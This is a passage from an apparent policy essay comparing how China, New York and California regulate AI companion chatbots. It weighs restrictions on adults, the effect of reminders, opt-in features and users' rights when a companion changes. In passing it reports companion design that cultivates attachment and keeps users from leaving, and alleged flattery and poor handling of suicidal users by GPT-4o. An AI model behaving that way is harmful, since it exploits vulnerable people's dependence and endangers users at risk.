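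Another country could copy the rules on reminders and on letting users leave, without adopting the political controls. Crisis monitoring is harder to separate from those controls in practice, because a Chinese company has to check the same private conversations for suicidal thoughts and forbidden opinions. If users suspect this, they may confide less, including about suicide.

The content rules also ban pornography for everyone, so a Chinese adult may have a virtual wife but not the kind of erotic role-play that Replika sold.

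### New York's 2025 law

New York's earlier companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), and protects adults as well as minors. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) shows that the law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by doing all of the following: remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts products "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that this exemption applies to ChatGPT, but the 2026 law exempts such a product only if it can't go beyond its purpose.

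New York requires a companion's operator to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and users have no right to sue, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The law doesn't restrict flattery, romance or attempts to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

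Xin (辛, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares this law and a similar Californian one with China's draft. In Xin's view, American law treats the user as a rational individual who decides how close to get to a machine, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's draft treats the user as a vulnerable person within a network of relationships. The contrast is useful but has become less sharp, because China's final rules leave adults free to choose a virtual partner, and New York and California have since gone well beyond notices for minors.

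### The case for restricting adults

Respect for people's choices usually assumes that they can change their minds, but dependence makes it harder to stop even when a person wants to. Some adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to enjoy conversations less but grew sadder when they ended, as one would expect if they had come to need the conversations without much liking them anymore.

Dependence alone doesn't make a relationship unfree, since people also depend on their husbands and wives. Dependence on a chatbot is different because a company can charge a monthly fee for the chatbot and change it overnight to keep the user talking longer. A company that profits from attachment has a reason to produce it, and knows far more than the user about which replies do so.

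Age is also a poor guide to who needs protection. A bereaved or severely depressed 40-year-old may be at greater risk than a contented 16-year-old. Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise China's rules for using too simple a standard to identify vulnerable groups and propose also considering people's mental condition. That would be fairer in principle, but a company would have to ask adults about their mental health or infer it from their conversations, and many would reasonably object to either.

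### The case for leaving adults free

The state lets competent adults choose friends who are bad for them, spend every evening on a video game or live alone, so it needs a particular reason, and evidence, to stop them from talking to a chatbot. According to Xin, California's 2025 bill would originally have barred companies from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there wasn't enough evidence of addiction to justify intervention, and legislators removed the clause. The objection would be even stronger if the rule applied to adults.

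Conversation with a companion chatbot is also more private than gambling in a casino. The state can enforce a limit on romance or confession only by having a person or program examine what people write when they think they are alone.

Some people have nobody else to talk to, and banning AI companions would not give them human company. Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek social comfort instead of just dealing with misuse on the surface. Users of Replika and GPT-4o showed how much adults can mind losing a companion, even one that may not have been good for them.

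A ban would also take companionship from many people who are not over-attached. The rough estimate from OpenAI's and Pew's figures is that at most about 4% of people who use ChatGPT for companionship are over-attached in a given week, which leaves at least 24 others for each over-attached user. Severe harm to one person might still outweigh a small loss to 24, but a rule against manipulative design could protect that person without taking anything of value from the others. The arguments about dependence and profit are therefore much better reasons to regulate how companies treat adults than to forbid adults a companion.

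### Whether reminders work

Notices and breaks are the mildest restrictions, and legislators like them because they leave the choice to the user. There is little evidence that they work. Han Kun asserts that people are much less likely to become emotionally dependent when they clearly know they are talking to a machine, but offers no data. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that neither China's approach nor California's had been tested at scale.

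Liu Xiaochun, a scholar quoted by Xinhua, wants systems to display "This is a machine, not a real person" when users begin to confuse the two. That may help someone who is deluded, but most attached users already know they are talking to a machine. Indirect evidence suggests the notice would do little for them. The studies by Schimmelpfennig, Namvarpour and their colleagues found that people who know a chatbot is artificial can still find it humanlike or grieve for it.

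A notice might also hurt someone who has just written that she has nobody, because she may take a reminder that she is talking to software as confirmation. In Kirk's trial, people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse afterwards. The trial tested a cold manner, not a reminder, so it only suggests that an abrupt change of tone could upset people.

The timing of these reminders is another weakness. A man who talks to his companion chatbot for an hour every night would see New York's notice 365 times a year and probably stop reading it. He would never see China's two-hour reminder, which reaches only people with very long sessions. It may be right to interrupt those people, although they may also be the least likely to listen.

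A limit that users set for themselves seems more promising. China requires time-limit settings in its mode for minors, and companies could offer them to adults at little cost. A woman who decides that half an hour a night is enough could set the chatbot to wind down the conversation after that. This would help her keep to her decision when she later wants to continue, but it wouldn't help people who never set a limit.

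### Opting in, and keeping a companion

A company could also start every adult with a fairly plain chatbot and let them turn on affection, unprompted messages or a lasting character. Judging by Kirk's trial, most users would lose little. The default would mainly help people who drift into a relationship with a chatbot while using it for something else. People who want a companion from the start would turn these features on at once, including some people the features would harm. Without an age check, many teenagers would turn them on too.

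Companies can put users at risk by changing or removing a companion they already have. China requires companies to give notice before ending a service, or to announce the closure promptly if they can't give notice. Companies must also let users copy their chat records, and generally need users' consent to share those records with anyone else. The consent rule would help users if a bankrupt service put their conversations up for sale. But the notice rule applies when a service ends, so it wouldn't cover a change like Replika's, which made the companion colder while the service kept running.

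A copy of the conversations doesn't preserve the companion either, since the character also depends on the model and its instructions. A right to keep using the old version would help users more. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, being able to return to it eased people's mourning, though only partly. But such a right could force a company to keep running a model that flatters people or handles suicidal users badly, as families allege GPT-4o did. A safer rule would require companies to give users notice, their records and the instructions that define the character, and to let them keep using the old model for a limited time unless the company had withdrawn it because it was dangerous.
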